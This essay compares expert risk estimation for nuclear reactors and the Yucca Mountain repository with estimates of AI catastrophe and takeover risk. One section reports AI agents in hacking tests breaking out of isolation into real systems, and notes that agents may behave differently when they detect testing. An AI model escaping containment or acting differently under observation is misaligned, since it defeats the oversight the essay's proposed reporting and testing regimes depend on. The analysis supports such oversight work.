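The NRC learns more from each year of operation by studying near misses. In its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, analysts enter the failures from a real event, such as the loss of a power line while a backup generator is under repair, into the plant's risk model as facts. They then calculate the probability that the remaining equipment and operators would have failed to prevent a core melt. The event counts as a precursor if that probability was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

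Analysts can add up the precursors' probabilities. If 100 reactors have 20 precursors in a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, the expected number of core damage events is 0.002. Dividing by 100 reactor-years gives 2 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which they can compare with the plants' own core damage frequencies.

In an early check of this kind, a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory examined reactor events from 1969 to 1979 and estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study. An industry review estimated a much lower rate. Much of the disagreement was about how likely operators were to stop a bad situation from damaging the core, which is itself a matter of judgment.

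Precursors are most valuable when someone acts on them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because of a misleading instrument reading of the amount of water in the reactor. They noticed the open valve in time, but operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake eighteen months later, did not.

Precursor analysis is partly circular, because the chance of core damage from a given starting point comes from the same kind of model that the analysts want to check. If the experts were wrong about pump seals, the precursor figure for a lost cooling supply will be wrong too. Real events can still reveal accident paths that analysts had missed. In 1999, more than 11 years before Fukushima, a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in western France and disabled several safety pumps at once.

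### Scoring forecasts of AI

AI researchers have no accident record of this kind, but some of their shorter-range forecasts now have answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 forecasting tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the results with what participants had expected. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to what AI systems actually achieved:

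| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Giving 25% to the outcome that occurred can be a respectable forecast if the forecaster spread the rest over several other outcomes, but giving 2.3% to something that happened within three years is harder to excuse.

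The domain experts thought each of the four results two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. All four results probably reflect the same general surprise, that AI progressed faster than expected. If so, together they favour the experts' view of AI progress by closer to 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent.

The same forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. An agency therefore can't correct AI forecasts by assuming that forecasters always expect too little change.

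The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters did no better on these questions than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not beat the trend rule.

Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. The accuracy scores therefore give an agency no good reason to prefer either the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe or the concerned group's.

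The errors about AI progress still matter, because the pace of progress is an early step in most accounts of catastrophe. An agency can correct for them if it has asked for separate risk estimates under slow and rapid progress. In a hypothetical example, a panel puts the risk at 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, for a total risk of 1.8%. If later evidence raises the chance of rapid progress to 80%, the agency can update the total to 4.2% without reconvening the panel. An agency that collected only the 1.8% could not make this correction.

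More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

### Break-ins by AI agents

In 2026, several AI developers found that agents they were testing for hacking skill had broken into real computer systems outside the tests. These incidents look like precursors because a safeguard meant to isolate the agents failed, and people stopped the damage before it became catastrophic.

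An NRC analyst would next calculate how likely the event was to have ended in disaster, but nobody can do this for AI with any confidence. It would require estimating the probability of each step between the break-in and a catastrophe: that the agent would have kept its access, that nobody would have noticed, and that it could have resisted being shut down or gained the means to kill on a large scale. Those estimates would come from the same disputed judgments that the precursor was supposed to check.

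The incidents are also a selected sample, because the testers had asked the agents to attack computers. They are better evidence about weak isolation and reckless pursuit of a task than about an AI system choosing to escape. People who think catastrophe unlikely can fairly point out that developers fixed the faults they found, though those who are worried can reply that the developers had expected the isolation to work.

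The incidents are still useful for checking the narrower estimates. An expert who gave a 1% chance that an agent would get out of a test and into a real company's systems during 2026 was probably wrong about that step, and an agency should ask why before relying on the expert's other answers. To turn the incidents into a rate, the agency would need to know how many tests the developers had run, because five break-ins in 1,000 runs imply a much greater danger than five in 10 million. American reactor owners have to report certain events to the NRC, which also knows how many hours each plant has run. An AI agency would need developers to report both their incidents and their number of test runs.

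Unlike reactor owners, AI developers can repeat a test thousands of times. By the same formula, 30,000 runs without a break-in would support a rate below 1 in 10,000 per run. But at that rate, agents performing a million tasks a day could still cause 100 break-ins a day. The bound also holds only if the agents behave in ordinary use as they did in the tests, and an agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently.

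## Comparing an elicited probability with a legal limit

An agency may have to compare an expert estimate with a legal limit long before any accident or test can check the estimate. This happened with estimates of volcanic risk near Yucca Mountain, the Nevada ridge where the US Department of Energy planned to bury highly radioactive waste.

Under the repository rules, the department could leave out of its safety assessment any event with less than 1 chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years, or 1 in 100 million per year if spread evenly. For more likely events, it had to estimate the radiation dose to people living nearby. The probability limit therefore determined which events the department had to study, while the repository's safety was judged against a separate limit on the dose.

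Volcanoes were a borderline case. Lathrop Wells, a small volcano about 20 kilometres south of the site, erupted roughly 80,000 years ago, and others had appeared in the region occasionally over the previous 10 million years. If magma (molten rock) rose through the repository and erupted, it could throw waste into the air with the ash, and people downwind would breathe it in. If the magma only flowed into the tunnels, it could break open the waste containers, and groundwater would slowly carry the contents away.

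### Drawing a zone around the volcanoes

The basic calculation, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain* (2008) sets it out, has two factors:

yearly chance of a hit = volcanic events per year in a zone × (area of repository ÷ area of zone)

Chih-Hsiang Ho and Eugene Smith of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, who worked for the state, published a simple version in 1998. They estimated about 3.7 events per million years in a zone of 1,953 square kilometres. For a repository of 8 square kilometres, that gives:

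3.7 in 1,000,000 × (8 ÷ 1,953) = 1.5 in 100 million

The answer depends heavily on where a geologist draws the zone. Halving the zone while keeping the same volcanoes and the mountain inside it doubles the result. If the boundary runs between the volcanoes and the mountain, the result falls towards the background rate for the wider region. Bruce Crowe, a geologist at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had led the department's volcano research, put that background rate at about 1 to 3 in a billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2004). He thought a repository in the middle of a volcanic zone would face about 1 in 10 million, and the legal limit lies between these two figures.

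Crowe also pointed out that a region with many volcanoes would give geologists plenty to count and a much firmer estimate, but would be a worse place to bury waste.

### The panel of 1996

*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) describes the 18-month project that the consulting firm Geomatrix ran for the department. The organisers asked 22 earth scientists for nominations, considered more than 70 names and invited 17 people. Ten accepted, four were too busy, and three, including people from the University of Nevada and from the research centre that advised the NRC, declined because of possible conflicts of interest.

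Nearly all of the ten experts were new to the Yucca Mountain data. They attended four workshops, went on two field trips to see the volcanoes and heard scientists, including Ho and Smith, argue for rival models. Each expert then spent two days with interviewers building a logic tree, a diagram with a branch for every assumption that might be right.

An expert might give a 60% weight to counting only the volcanoes of the past million years and 40% to counting those of the past five million. If the expert split each weight evenly between two maps of the volcanic zone, each combination using the shorter period would get 30%. A computer calculated the chance of a hit for every combination, which produced a probability distribution for each expert. The experts saw their results, defended them in front of the others and could revise them. The organisers then averaged the ten distributions with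 equal weights. These steps were much the same as those the NRC's 1996 rules recommend.

### Ten experts and one line

*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* gives these results, in hits per 100 million years. The legal limit on this scale is 1.

| Expert | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Duffield | 0.16 | 0.009 to 0.43 |
| McBirney | 0.43 | 0.07 to 1.8 |
| Walker | 0.58 | 0.10 to 1.5 |
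| Kuntz | 0.99 | 0.03 to 3.1 |
| Crowe | 1.1 | 0.07 to 3.5 |
| Carlson | 1.4 | 0.10 to 4.5 |
| Fisher | 1.8 | 0.34 to 4.1 |
| Sheridan | 1.8 | 0.29 to 4.7 |
| Hackett | 3.0 | 0.56 to 7.8 |
| Thompson | 3.3 | 0.72 to 7.4 |
| Panel combined | 1.5 | 0.05 to 4.9 |

Later documents usually give the combined mean as 1.7, because the department changed the repository's layout and recalculated the result in 2003. The experts' judgments had not changed. An industry study from 2005 uses 1.6. All three figures come from the same panel.

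The highest expert mean was about 20 times the lowest. Six means were clearly above the limit, and Kuntz's was so close to it that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts seven experts "at or above" the limit. The median of the combined distribution was about 0.9, so the panel's combined judgment was that the true frequency was slightly more likely than not to be below the limit. The distribution's mean was above the limit because of the long upper tail.

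Other reasonable choices would also have brought the result below the legal limit. Magma reaches the surface through dikes, upright sheets of molten rock that can be kilometres long, so a volcano some distance away can send magma into the repository. When the organisers treated each volcano as a single point, ignoring its dikes, the mean fell from 1.5 to 0.57. Replacing Hackett and Thompson with two experts who agreed with Duffield would have lowered the mean from 1.5 to 0.86.

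The department agreed to compare the mean with the limit, so it had to include volcanoes in its assessment. It used the panel's whole distribution, not just the mean. Including volcanoes took years of work on how magma flows into tunnels and damages containers, and how wind and water move contaminated ash.

A result just below the line would have spared the department that work, although the danger would have been practically the same. Suppose, using invented doses, that an eruption would give someone living nearby 1,000 millirem of radiation a year, and that the ash stayed equally dangerous for a thousand years. By the end of that period, the dose multiplied by its probability would be about 0.017 millirem a year if the annual chance of an eruption were 1.7 in 100 million, and about 0.009 if it were 0.9 in 100 million. The legal limit on dose was 15 millirem a year. The assessments that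 the NRC's advisers reviewed also put the probability-weighted dose from volcanoes at a fraction of the limit.

A sharp legal limit therefore gives each side a reason to fight over a factor of two that hardly affects anyone's safety. The side that wants to skip the analysis needs only a modest reduction in the estimated probability, such as one from a smaller repository or a different average.

### Nevada's objections

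Nevada's scientists thought the panel's estimate was too low. In 1997, Ho and Smith published a range of 14 to 300 in 100 million. The top of that range is 200 times the panel's mean of 1.5 in 100 million. Their 1998 paper gave results from three models. The simplest also gave 1.5, the second gave about 1.1 to 2.8, and the third gave 31.

Smith and his colleagues later argued that the panel, the department and the NRC had all understated the uncertainty about how often volcanoes form. They believed that the volcanoes near Yucca Mountain drew on the same area of hot rock deep underground as the much more active Lunar Crater field, farther north. If so, eruptions near the repository could become about four times as frequent.

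Geologists working for the department replied that the two fields had behaved very differently. Over roughly the past two million years, Lunar Crater produced about 80 volcanic cones and the Yucca Mountain region eight, and the chemistry of the lava also differs. Scientists who advised the NRC tested the highest estimates against the number of known volcanoes. If magma crossed the repository area once in a million years on average, the surrounding region should have had 40 to 192 new volcanoes in the past million years, but geologists know of only eight in the past 1.8 million. This is strong evidence against such a high rate in the past, though weaker evidence against Smith's view that the rate could rise.

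The choice of panel members also deserves criticism. Crowe, who had run the department's volcano studies, joined the panel, while the scientists from the University of Nevada and the NRC's research centre stood aside because of possible conflicts of interest. The mean is still 1.5 without Crowe, but the absence of Nevada's views could have mattered much more. An eleventh expert with the 31 from Ho and Smith's third model would have raised the mean to 4.2.

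### Shrader-Frechette's critique

Before the panel met, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette had argued in *Burying Uncertainty* (1993) that the department's assessors presented personal judgments about the distant future as scientific findings. She also accused them of arguing from ignorance, by treating the lack of proof that the site would fail as a reason to accept it. Nobody can check such judgments in time to act on them, because that would mean watching a repository for 10,000 years. She preferred to keep the waste in monitored storage, where people could still reach it while research continued.

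The volcano panel addressed some of these complaints. Each expert signed a written account of the reasons behind the estimate, and readers can see how much the result depends on each assumption. The panel also reasoned from a record of actual eruptions. But better documentation doesn't make a forecast testable, so that part of her criticism still applies.

### The NRC's own figure

NRC staff used a single value of 1 in 10 million per year in their own calculations instead of the panel's estimate. That value is ten times the limit and close to the top of most published ranges. In 2000 the department agreed to show its results at that probability alongside its preferred figures.

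The NRC's waste advisory committee called the staff's choice overly conservative and wanted a range instead. The staff answered that the probability-weighted dose rises in proportion to the probability, so anyone who prefers another value can rescale the result. That is a good defence, and it suggests that the exact probability mattered less than the effort spent on it would imply.

By 2004, according to NRC staff, the models of the department, the state and the NRC all gave probabilities above the limit. Rival estimates that differed 200-fold led to the same decision about whether to study volcanoes. Crowe told the advisory committee that much of the remaining argument was "just modeling noise around some numbers." He wanted researchers to move on to the consequences of an eruption, which he thought were the real uncertainty.

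### The organisers' defence

Coppersmith and Perman denied that judgment had replaced science, writing that expert judgment is not a "substitute for data". They argued that maps, ages and chemical analyses don't contain a probability, so somebody always has to interpret them, and a formal panel makes the interpretation visible.

They also defended how they had treated dissenting views. Ho and Smith had presented their models at a workshop, and one of the organising team had met them to make sure the panel would understand the models correctly. At the last workshop, the experts agreed that their answers represented the wider profession without systematic bias. That agreement is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of their own bias. The project's peer reviewers were not very independent either, since they belonged to the team that ran it.

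The statistical defence is stronger. Differences between experts accounted for only about a third of the total uncertainty. The rest was each expert's own uncertainty, much of it because there were so few volcanoes to count. To test whether a second panel would give a different answer, the organisers had a computer draw 1,000 new panels at random from the ten experts, allowing repeats. The results were stable enough for them to conclude that the answer would not differ significantly.

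That conclusion is reasonable if "significantly" means severalfold, but a much smaller difference mattered under the law. When panels are redrawn in the same way from the ten experts' means, the average falls below the limit about 7% of the time. The test also assumes that the ten experts fairly represent the profession, so it can't show what an omitted point of view would have added.

### Buried volcanoes

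The panel's estimate soon began to go out of date. Basalt, the dark rock that these volcanoes produce, disturbs the earth's magnetic field, so an aircraft carrying a magnetometer can detect it under sand and gravel. Surveys published in 2000 and 2002 found new disturbances near the site. Researchers advising the NRC thought the region might have twice as many volcanoes as geologists had recognised, and that this could raise the probability by anything from a negligible amount to a factor of ten.

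The department calculated that extra buried volcanoes would raise the panel's estimate only modestly. Its scientists suggested that 20 more would raise it by about 40%, from 1.7 to roughly 2.4. The NRC staff said this was not an adequate basis for judging the new data. In 2003 the department agreed to do a more detailed survey, drill into some of the anomalies and reconvene a panel.

Drillers investigated seven of the anomalies. Some were displaced blocks of older rock. The basalts they found had erupted between about 3.8 million and 11 million years ago, too long ago to suggest a recent burst of activity. In 2007, two scientists connected with the advisory committee used the new ages in the NRC's model and calculated a probability of 4.2 in 100 million.

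The new panel had eight members, six of them from the original ten. In 1996, those six had averaged 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the full panel, so the change in membership alone might have raised the result. One of the newcomers, Chuck Connor, had developed models for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that gave 1 to 10 in 100 million. According to the NRC, most members were giving more weight to recent eruptions and allowing for fewer hidden ones.

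The legal question had also changed. The 1996 experts had considered only the next 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal court ruled that this period was too short for the safety standard, and the government later extended it to a million years. The second panel therefore had to estimate the probability for both periods. A yearly chance of 1.7 in 100 million amounts to 1.7 in 10,000 over 10,000 years and 1.7 in 100 over a million years.

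The department applied for its licence in June 2008, before the new panel had finished, and relied on the 1996 estimate. The updated mean, published later that year, was still a few parts in 100 million and again above the limit. In the 12 years between the estimates, geologists had learned more, the repository had a new layout and the law covered a longer period, though the mountain itself had not changed.

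### What became of the challenges

Nevada filed more than 200 challenges to the licence application, some of them about volcanoes. The NRC's licensing boards agreed in 2009 to hear most of the challenges. The new administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and the hearings stopped in 2011, before any judge had ruled on the volcano estimate.

After a court ordered the NRC to continue its review, the staff concluded that the department had met the long-term safety requirements. They still advised against a construction permit because the department lacked the necessary land and water rights. The staff's conclusion supports the department's case, but it is not a judgment on Nevada's evidence after cross-examination. The legal system therefore never tested whether a court-like hearing can decide between experts on such a question.

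### Setting a tolerance for AI

Since 2025, researchers have proposed similar comparisons for AI. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the ransomware model described earlier, recommend that a developer first state its risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that it will accept over a given period. The developer then models how the harm could happen and works backwards from its tolerance to set a practical limit on how dangerous the system's abilities may become and a minimum standard for its safeguards.

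Suppose that the tolerance is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a cyber attack that costs over $1 billion, and that a system able to solve certain hacking tasks would raise the modelled chance to 4 in 1,000 if nobody restricted its use. Before releasing such a system, the developer would need safeguards that prevent at least three quarters of the expected attacks. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly define in advance which risks they will accept, although they don't have to state a numerical probability.

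Most AI companies' own frameworks use capability thresholds instead. A company names an ability it considers dangerous and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, counts a model as highly capable in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. Testers can look for that ability within weeks. To calculate the probability of an attack, the company would also need to know how many people want to carry one out, how often they would succeed and how the authorities would respond.

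*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because the risk estimates are still unreliable. This is sensible, but somebody still has to make a judgment about probability to decide why help for novices calls for stronger safeguards and a slightly lower ability does not. If the company never writes down the risk estimate behind that decision, outsiders can't challenge it.

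### A 250-fold disagreement

The sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% from the adversarial collaboration are equivalent to constant annual risks of roughly 1 in 75,000 and 1 in 260 over the 75 years or so to 2100. A legal limit could be below both, above both or between them.

| Yearly limit | Sceptics' estimate | Concerned group's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Below the limit | Below the limit |
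| 1 in 1,000 | Below | Above |
| 1 in 10,000 | Below | Above |
| 1 in 1 million | Above | Above |
| 1 in 100 million | Above | Above |

Whether the estimated risk meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 depends entirely on which group the agency believes. Averaging the groups' estimates doesn't resolve this, because the result varies almost eightfold depending on which type of average the agency uses.

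Even for the strictest limits, an agency couldn't safely say that everyone agrees the risk is too high. The sceptics' estimate is over 1,000 times the Yucca Mountain limit of 1 in 100 million, but it may depend on the answer format. The median "1 in X" answer for extinction from any cause comes to less than 1 in a billion per year, which is below that limit.

A strict limit works better as a trigger for more study than as a ban. At Yucca Mountain, exceeding the limit required the Department of Energy to analyse the volcanic hazard, but the department could still seek a licence. If an AI developer that exceeded a limit only had to model the danger and publish its tests, a mistaken estimate would waste time and money. If exceeding the limit could shut the company down, people would go to court over even twofold differences in the estimate.

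The AI estimates also cover more than an agency usually has to decide on. They include everything anyone builds before 2100, whereas the volcano panel estimated the danger to one site. To license a single model, an agency would have to estimate that model's share of the total danger. If one expert attributes 1% of the danger to the model and another 10%, the 250-fold disagreement could become 2,500-fold.

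Limits on things that testers can measure avoid most of this. An agency could require that agents break out of a test environment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, which a developer can check by repeating the test often enough. People who are more or less worried about AI could accept the result even if they disagreed about what would happen after a break-out.

An agency could also require a given reduction in risk instead of limiting the total. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the share of successful attempts to misuse a model from 20% to 2%. Both groups should then reduce their estimates for that kind of misuse tenfold, whatever figures they started with. The agency can require the tenfold reduction without settling the dispute over the total risk. But if the concerned group is right, the remaining risk may still be intolerable, and the measured reduction lasts only until attackers find a way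 around the safeguard.

Any of these limits would need a review date. The second volcano panel took about four years, which was tolerable for a hazard that changes over hundreds of thousands of years. An AI developer might replace its leading model several times in that period. An agency could instead decide in advance which events would reopen an estimate, such as a model passing tests that the experts had assumed no model could pass.

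## Deciding what the number may be used for

Once an agency publishes an estimate, others use it too, often for purposes the evidence can't support. For example, officials and companies used the results of the NRC's Reactor Safety Study to reassure the public. A little over three years after publishing the study, the agency withdrew its support for the headline figures.

### One in five billion

Bartel's (2016) *WASH-1400*, a history written for the NRC, describes a 1957 report that gave alarming consequences for a worst-case reactor accident but no realistic probability. Some experts had refused to estimate one because an answer would support the idea that it could be calculated. A 1965 update found even worse consequences because reactors had grown larger. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, decided not to publish the update. When Senator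 Mike Gravel asked for it in 1970, the Commission refused and promised a new study, which became the Reactor Safety Study.

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work from 1972. His team analysed two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, and extended the results to the 100 reactors the Commission expected to be running by about 1980. The Commission wanted the study partly to help it advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much nuclear companies must pay after an accident.

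The NRC had taken over the Commission's regulatory work by the time the final version came out in October 1975. Its press release put the chance that a person living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, according to the policy statement that Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, later sent to Congress. If 15 million people lived near the plants, that would mean about one such death every 330 years. The figure counted deaths soon after an accident, and the study's estimates of later cancers were less prominent.

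The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) called the draft study a significant breakthrough, agreed that the risk was very low, and thought the study overstated how often cores would melt. But they also wrote that Rasmussen's team had dismissed severe earthquakes too readily, and that using medians instead of means made the accident probabilities about half what they should have been. No calculation supported the stated uncertainty in the final risk figures. The NRC therefore had good reason to attach a warning to the one-in-five-billion figure.

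The Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the outside critics, published a 200-page analysis of the study. Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired a committee that oversaw the NRC, was more troubled by how people were using the study. In 1977 he asked for an independent group to write a new summary, but the NRC set up a technical review of the whole study instead. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, he complained that supporters had used the study to help pass the Price-Anderson Act and to tell the public to relax.

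### What the review group found

Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the seven-member review group. It included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as Herbert Kouts, who later reviewed NUREG-1150. The group reported in September 1978.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain its error range was too narrow but could not say by how much.

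The group had found some mistakes that overstated the risk and others that understated it. The study dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, in which a single fault disables several machines. If two pumps each fail once in 100 tries and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 tries. But if one failure in ten comes from a shared cause, such as the same maintenance mistake, both fail together about once in 1,000 tries. The group was also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study had concluded.

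On the other hand, Rasmussen's team had used many cautious assumptions from reactor licensing and left out operators' ability to improvise. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables, and operators made emergency repairs to shut the reactor down safely.

Lewis and his colleagues also faulted the peer review. They found that the study team had ignored or evaded some valid criticisms, and that reviewers struggled to trace calculations through the report because it was so hard to follow. They criticized some of the critics too, writing that a "peer comment" on reactor safety had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Good comments were lost among the rest, and part of the NRC staff had developed what the group called, at worst, a "siege mentality".

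The group accepted subjective probabilities under some conditions. Its example was horse racing, where final betting odds agree remarkably well with results over many races. Experienced people can give reliable probabilities for a system they know well. But bettors see the result of every race within minutes, and people estimating the probability of a core melt don't get that kind of feedback.

The group thought the method itself was sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely. One member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than operating experience alone could prove. By then, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt, which supported an upper bound of about 1 in 100 per year. The study's estimate of roughly 1 in 20,000 was 200 times lower, so confidence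 in it depended almost entirely on the model.

### The instructions of January 1979

The NRC's commissioners accepted the findings on 18 January 1979. They withdrew any past endorsement of the study's summary and declared its estimate of the overall risk unreliable. In the same statement, they supported wider use of risk assessment. Their instructions to the staff, which Hendrie also sent to Congress, set different conditions for different uses:

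| Use of the study or its methods | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Comparing alternative designs or requirements | Allowed, if the staff explicitly considered the review group's criticisms |
| Ranking accident sequences by importance | Allowed, if the plants were similar enough and a lack of data did not spoil the comparison |
| Estimating how often a subsystem fails | Only with adequate data, and with either measured uncertainty or a cautious analysis |
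| Comparing nuclear power with other dangers | Only with a statement of the wide uncertainty |
| Serving as the principal basis for a regulatory decision | Not allowed |

The staff also had to send the review group's report to everyone known to have received the study. From then on, they could distribute the study's summary only with that report and the new policy statement.

The commissioners' trust in comparisons is justified when an error changes both estimates by the same factor. Suppose analysts estimate that a certain flood happens once in 1,000 years, and that it would melt the core one time in 10 with design A and one time in 50 with design B. By these estimates, A is five times as risky as B. If floods are really ten times as common, both totals are ten times too low, but the ratio between them is still correct. Comparisons are less reliable when the error affects only one side.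 If the barrier that protects design B works much worse than the analysts think, B could be as dangerous as A.

The NRC had already checked how far its own decisions depended on the study. Stephen Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer, circulated a December 1978 staff survey that found many mentions of the study but only a few cases where it played a substantive role. Three needed reconsideration, including a safety objective for accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down. However, most of the NRC's letters on the subject had not properly explained the uncertainty, and the staff acknowledged that the results might have been used improperly to calm specific technical concerns. Most of the damage therefore came from what the agency told other people.

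The Kouts committee later recalled, in the report that Taylor sent to the commissioners, that the NRC had told its staff to avoid the study and its methods in regulation. Newspaper headlines at the time gave a similar impression. The instructions were more careful and listed permitted uses in detail, but people can easily remember such a list as a ban.

### The industry's reply and Three Mile Island

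The nuclear industry answered that reactor safety had never depended on the study. In the television discussion, John Taylor of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse credited design standards and several layers of backup equipment, and said the industry had not loosened its standards because of the study. Henry Kendall, a physicist who had helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the review had demolished the claim that reactors were proven safe, but he accepted that nobody had proved them unsafe either. Lewis took a middle view, that people knew less about reactor safety than they had believed.

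In a report for EPRI, the utilities' research institute, the consulting firm Science Applications argued that the study was probably too pessimistic. It judged the average estimate to be too high by a factor of 12, or at worst too low by a factor of less than four. It agreed with the review group that the error range was too small, by a factor of 13 in its own judgment.

The later record does not support the industry's correction. Applied to the core melt estimate, it would lower the rate from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year. American reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years and have had one severe accident at a commercial power plant of modern size. The chance of at least one such accident would be about 2% at the industry's rate, compared with 22% at the study's own rate.

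That accident happened at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the commissioners' statement. It began with a small leak, which the study had ranked as a greater risk than a sudden break of the largest pipe. Rasmussen's team had not identified the exact sequence of failures and mistakes, but they were right that the containment would hold.

Six months before the accident, Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's findings about small leaks and human error. The agency had publicised the study's least reliable result, its estimate of overall risk, and done too little with one of the most useful. Nobody can know whether better priorities would have prevented the accident. But the ranking was available in 1975, and the agency could have acted on it without believing the estimate of one in five billion.

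The accident revived interest in risk assessment, but the NRC was still slow to act on some of the study's rankings. Rasmussen's team had identified the loss of all electric power as an important danger, yet the agency didn't issue a rule on it until 1988.

### Using the number as one consideration

The NRC calls its later approach "risk-informed" regulation. A 1995 policy statement encouraged using risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, but only to complement fixed engineering requirements and defence in depth. In 1998 the agency issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, which explains how a plant owner can use risk numbers to support a change to its licence.

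Suppose a plant owner wants permission to keep a backup generator out of service for repairs for 14 days instead of three. Reviewers check whether the change complies with existing rules, keeps several layers of protection and leaves enough safety margin. They also check whether any increase in risk is small and whether the owner will monitor the results. The guide treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million per year as very small. An increase of up to 1 in 100,000 may be acceptable if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000.

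If the longer repair time raised the frequency from 3.5 to 3.55 in 100,000, the increase would be 0.5 in a million, which would pass the numerical check. The reviewers could still refuse the longer repair time if the plant had no other backup power during the repair. They also treat the numerical boundaries as approximate, so a small difference in an estimate is less decisive than it was in the dispute over volcanoes near Yucca Mountain.

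Critics doubt that the numbers are good enough even for this. After the Union of Concerned Scientists attacked plant risk studies in 2000, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor safety advisers responded in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*. They agreed that risk assessments needed quality standards, but rejected the idea that managing a risk requires knowing its probability accurately. They also argued that different results for sister plants often reflect differences in design or operation, and that staff investigate the causes before using the numbers.

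The advisers have the better argument about accuracy, because an engineer can strengthen the weakest part of a plant without knowing its exact failure rate. But the critics are right that somebody has to check each study before relying on it. An NRC review of the staff's practice found that a particular strength of risk assessment is the structure it gives to an issue, which is useful even when the final number is doubtful.

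### The estimates of autumn 2026

Estimates of AI risk reached the public without such a procedure. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He replied that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

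Two months later Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned in a lecture that AI could escape human control within about three years. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported the lecture. Other reports gave numbers:

- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported his estimate for the following year.
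- EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) made the three-year figure conditional on AI companies failing to take proactive steps.
- Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview in which Christiano spoke as a private citizen, summarised a third estimate: a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

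A panel's organisers would have asked both men to say more. Hubinger named a clear event and a period but gave no upper figure, so "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. He also didn't specify what governments and companies would do in the meantime. "Takeover" needs a definition too, because people who give such estimates mean different things by catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

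Christiano's estimates are more useful together than separately. If a takeover within a year would require a superintelligent system of the kind he described, then 10% divided by one in three implies a 30% chance that such a system would take over. A 10% risk in the first year and 50% over three years would also imply a 44% risk over the second and third years if the world survived the first. An interviewer could ask him whether he accepts those figures, and whether the 10% depends on the same condition as the 50%. If he didn't accept them, he would have to revise one of his original estimates.

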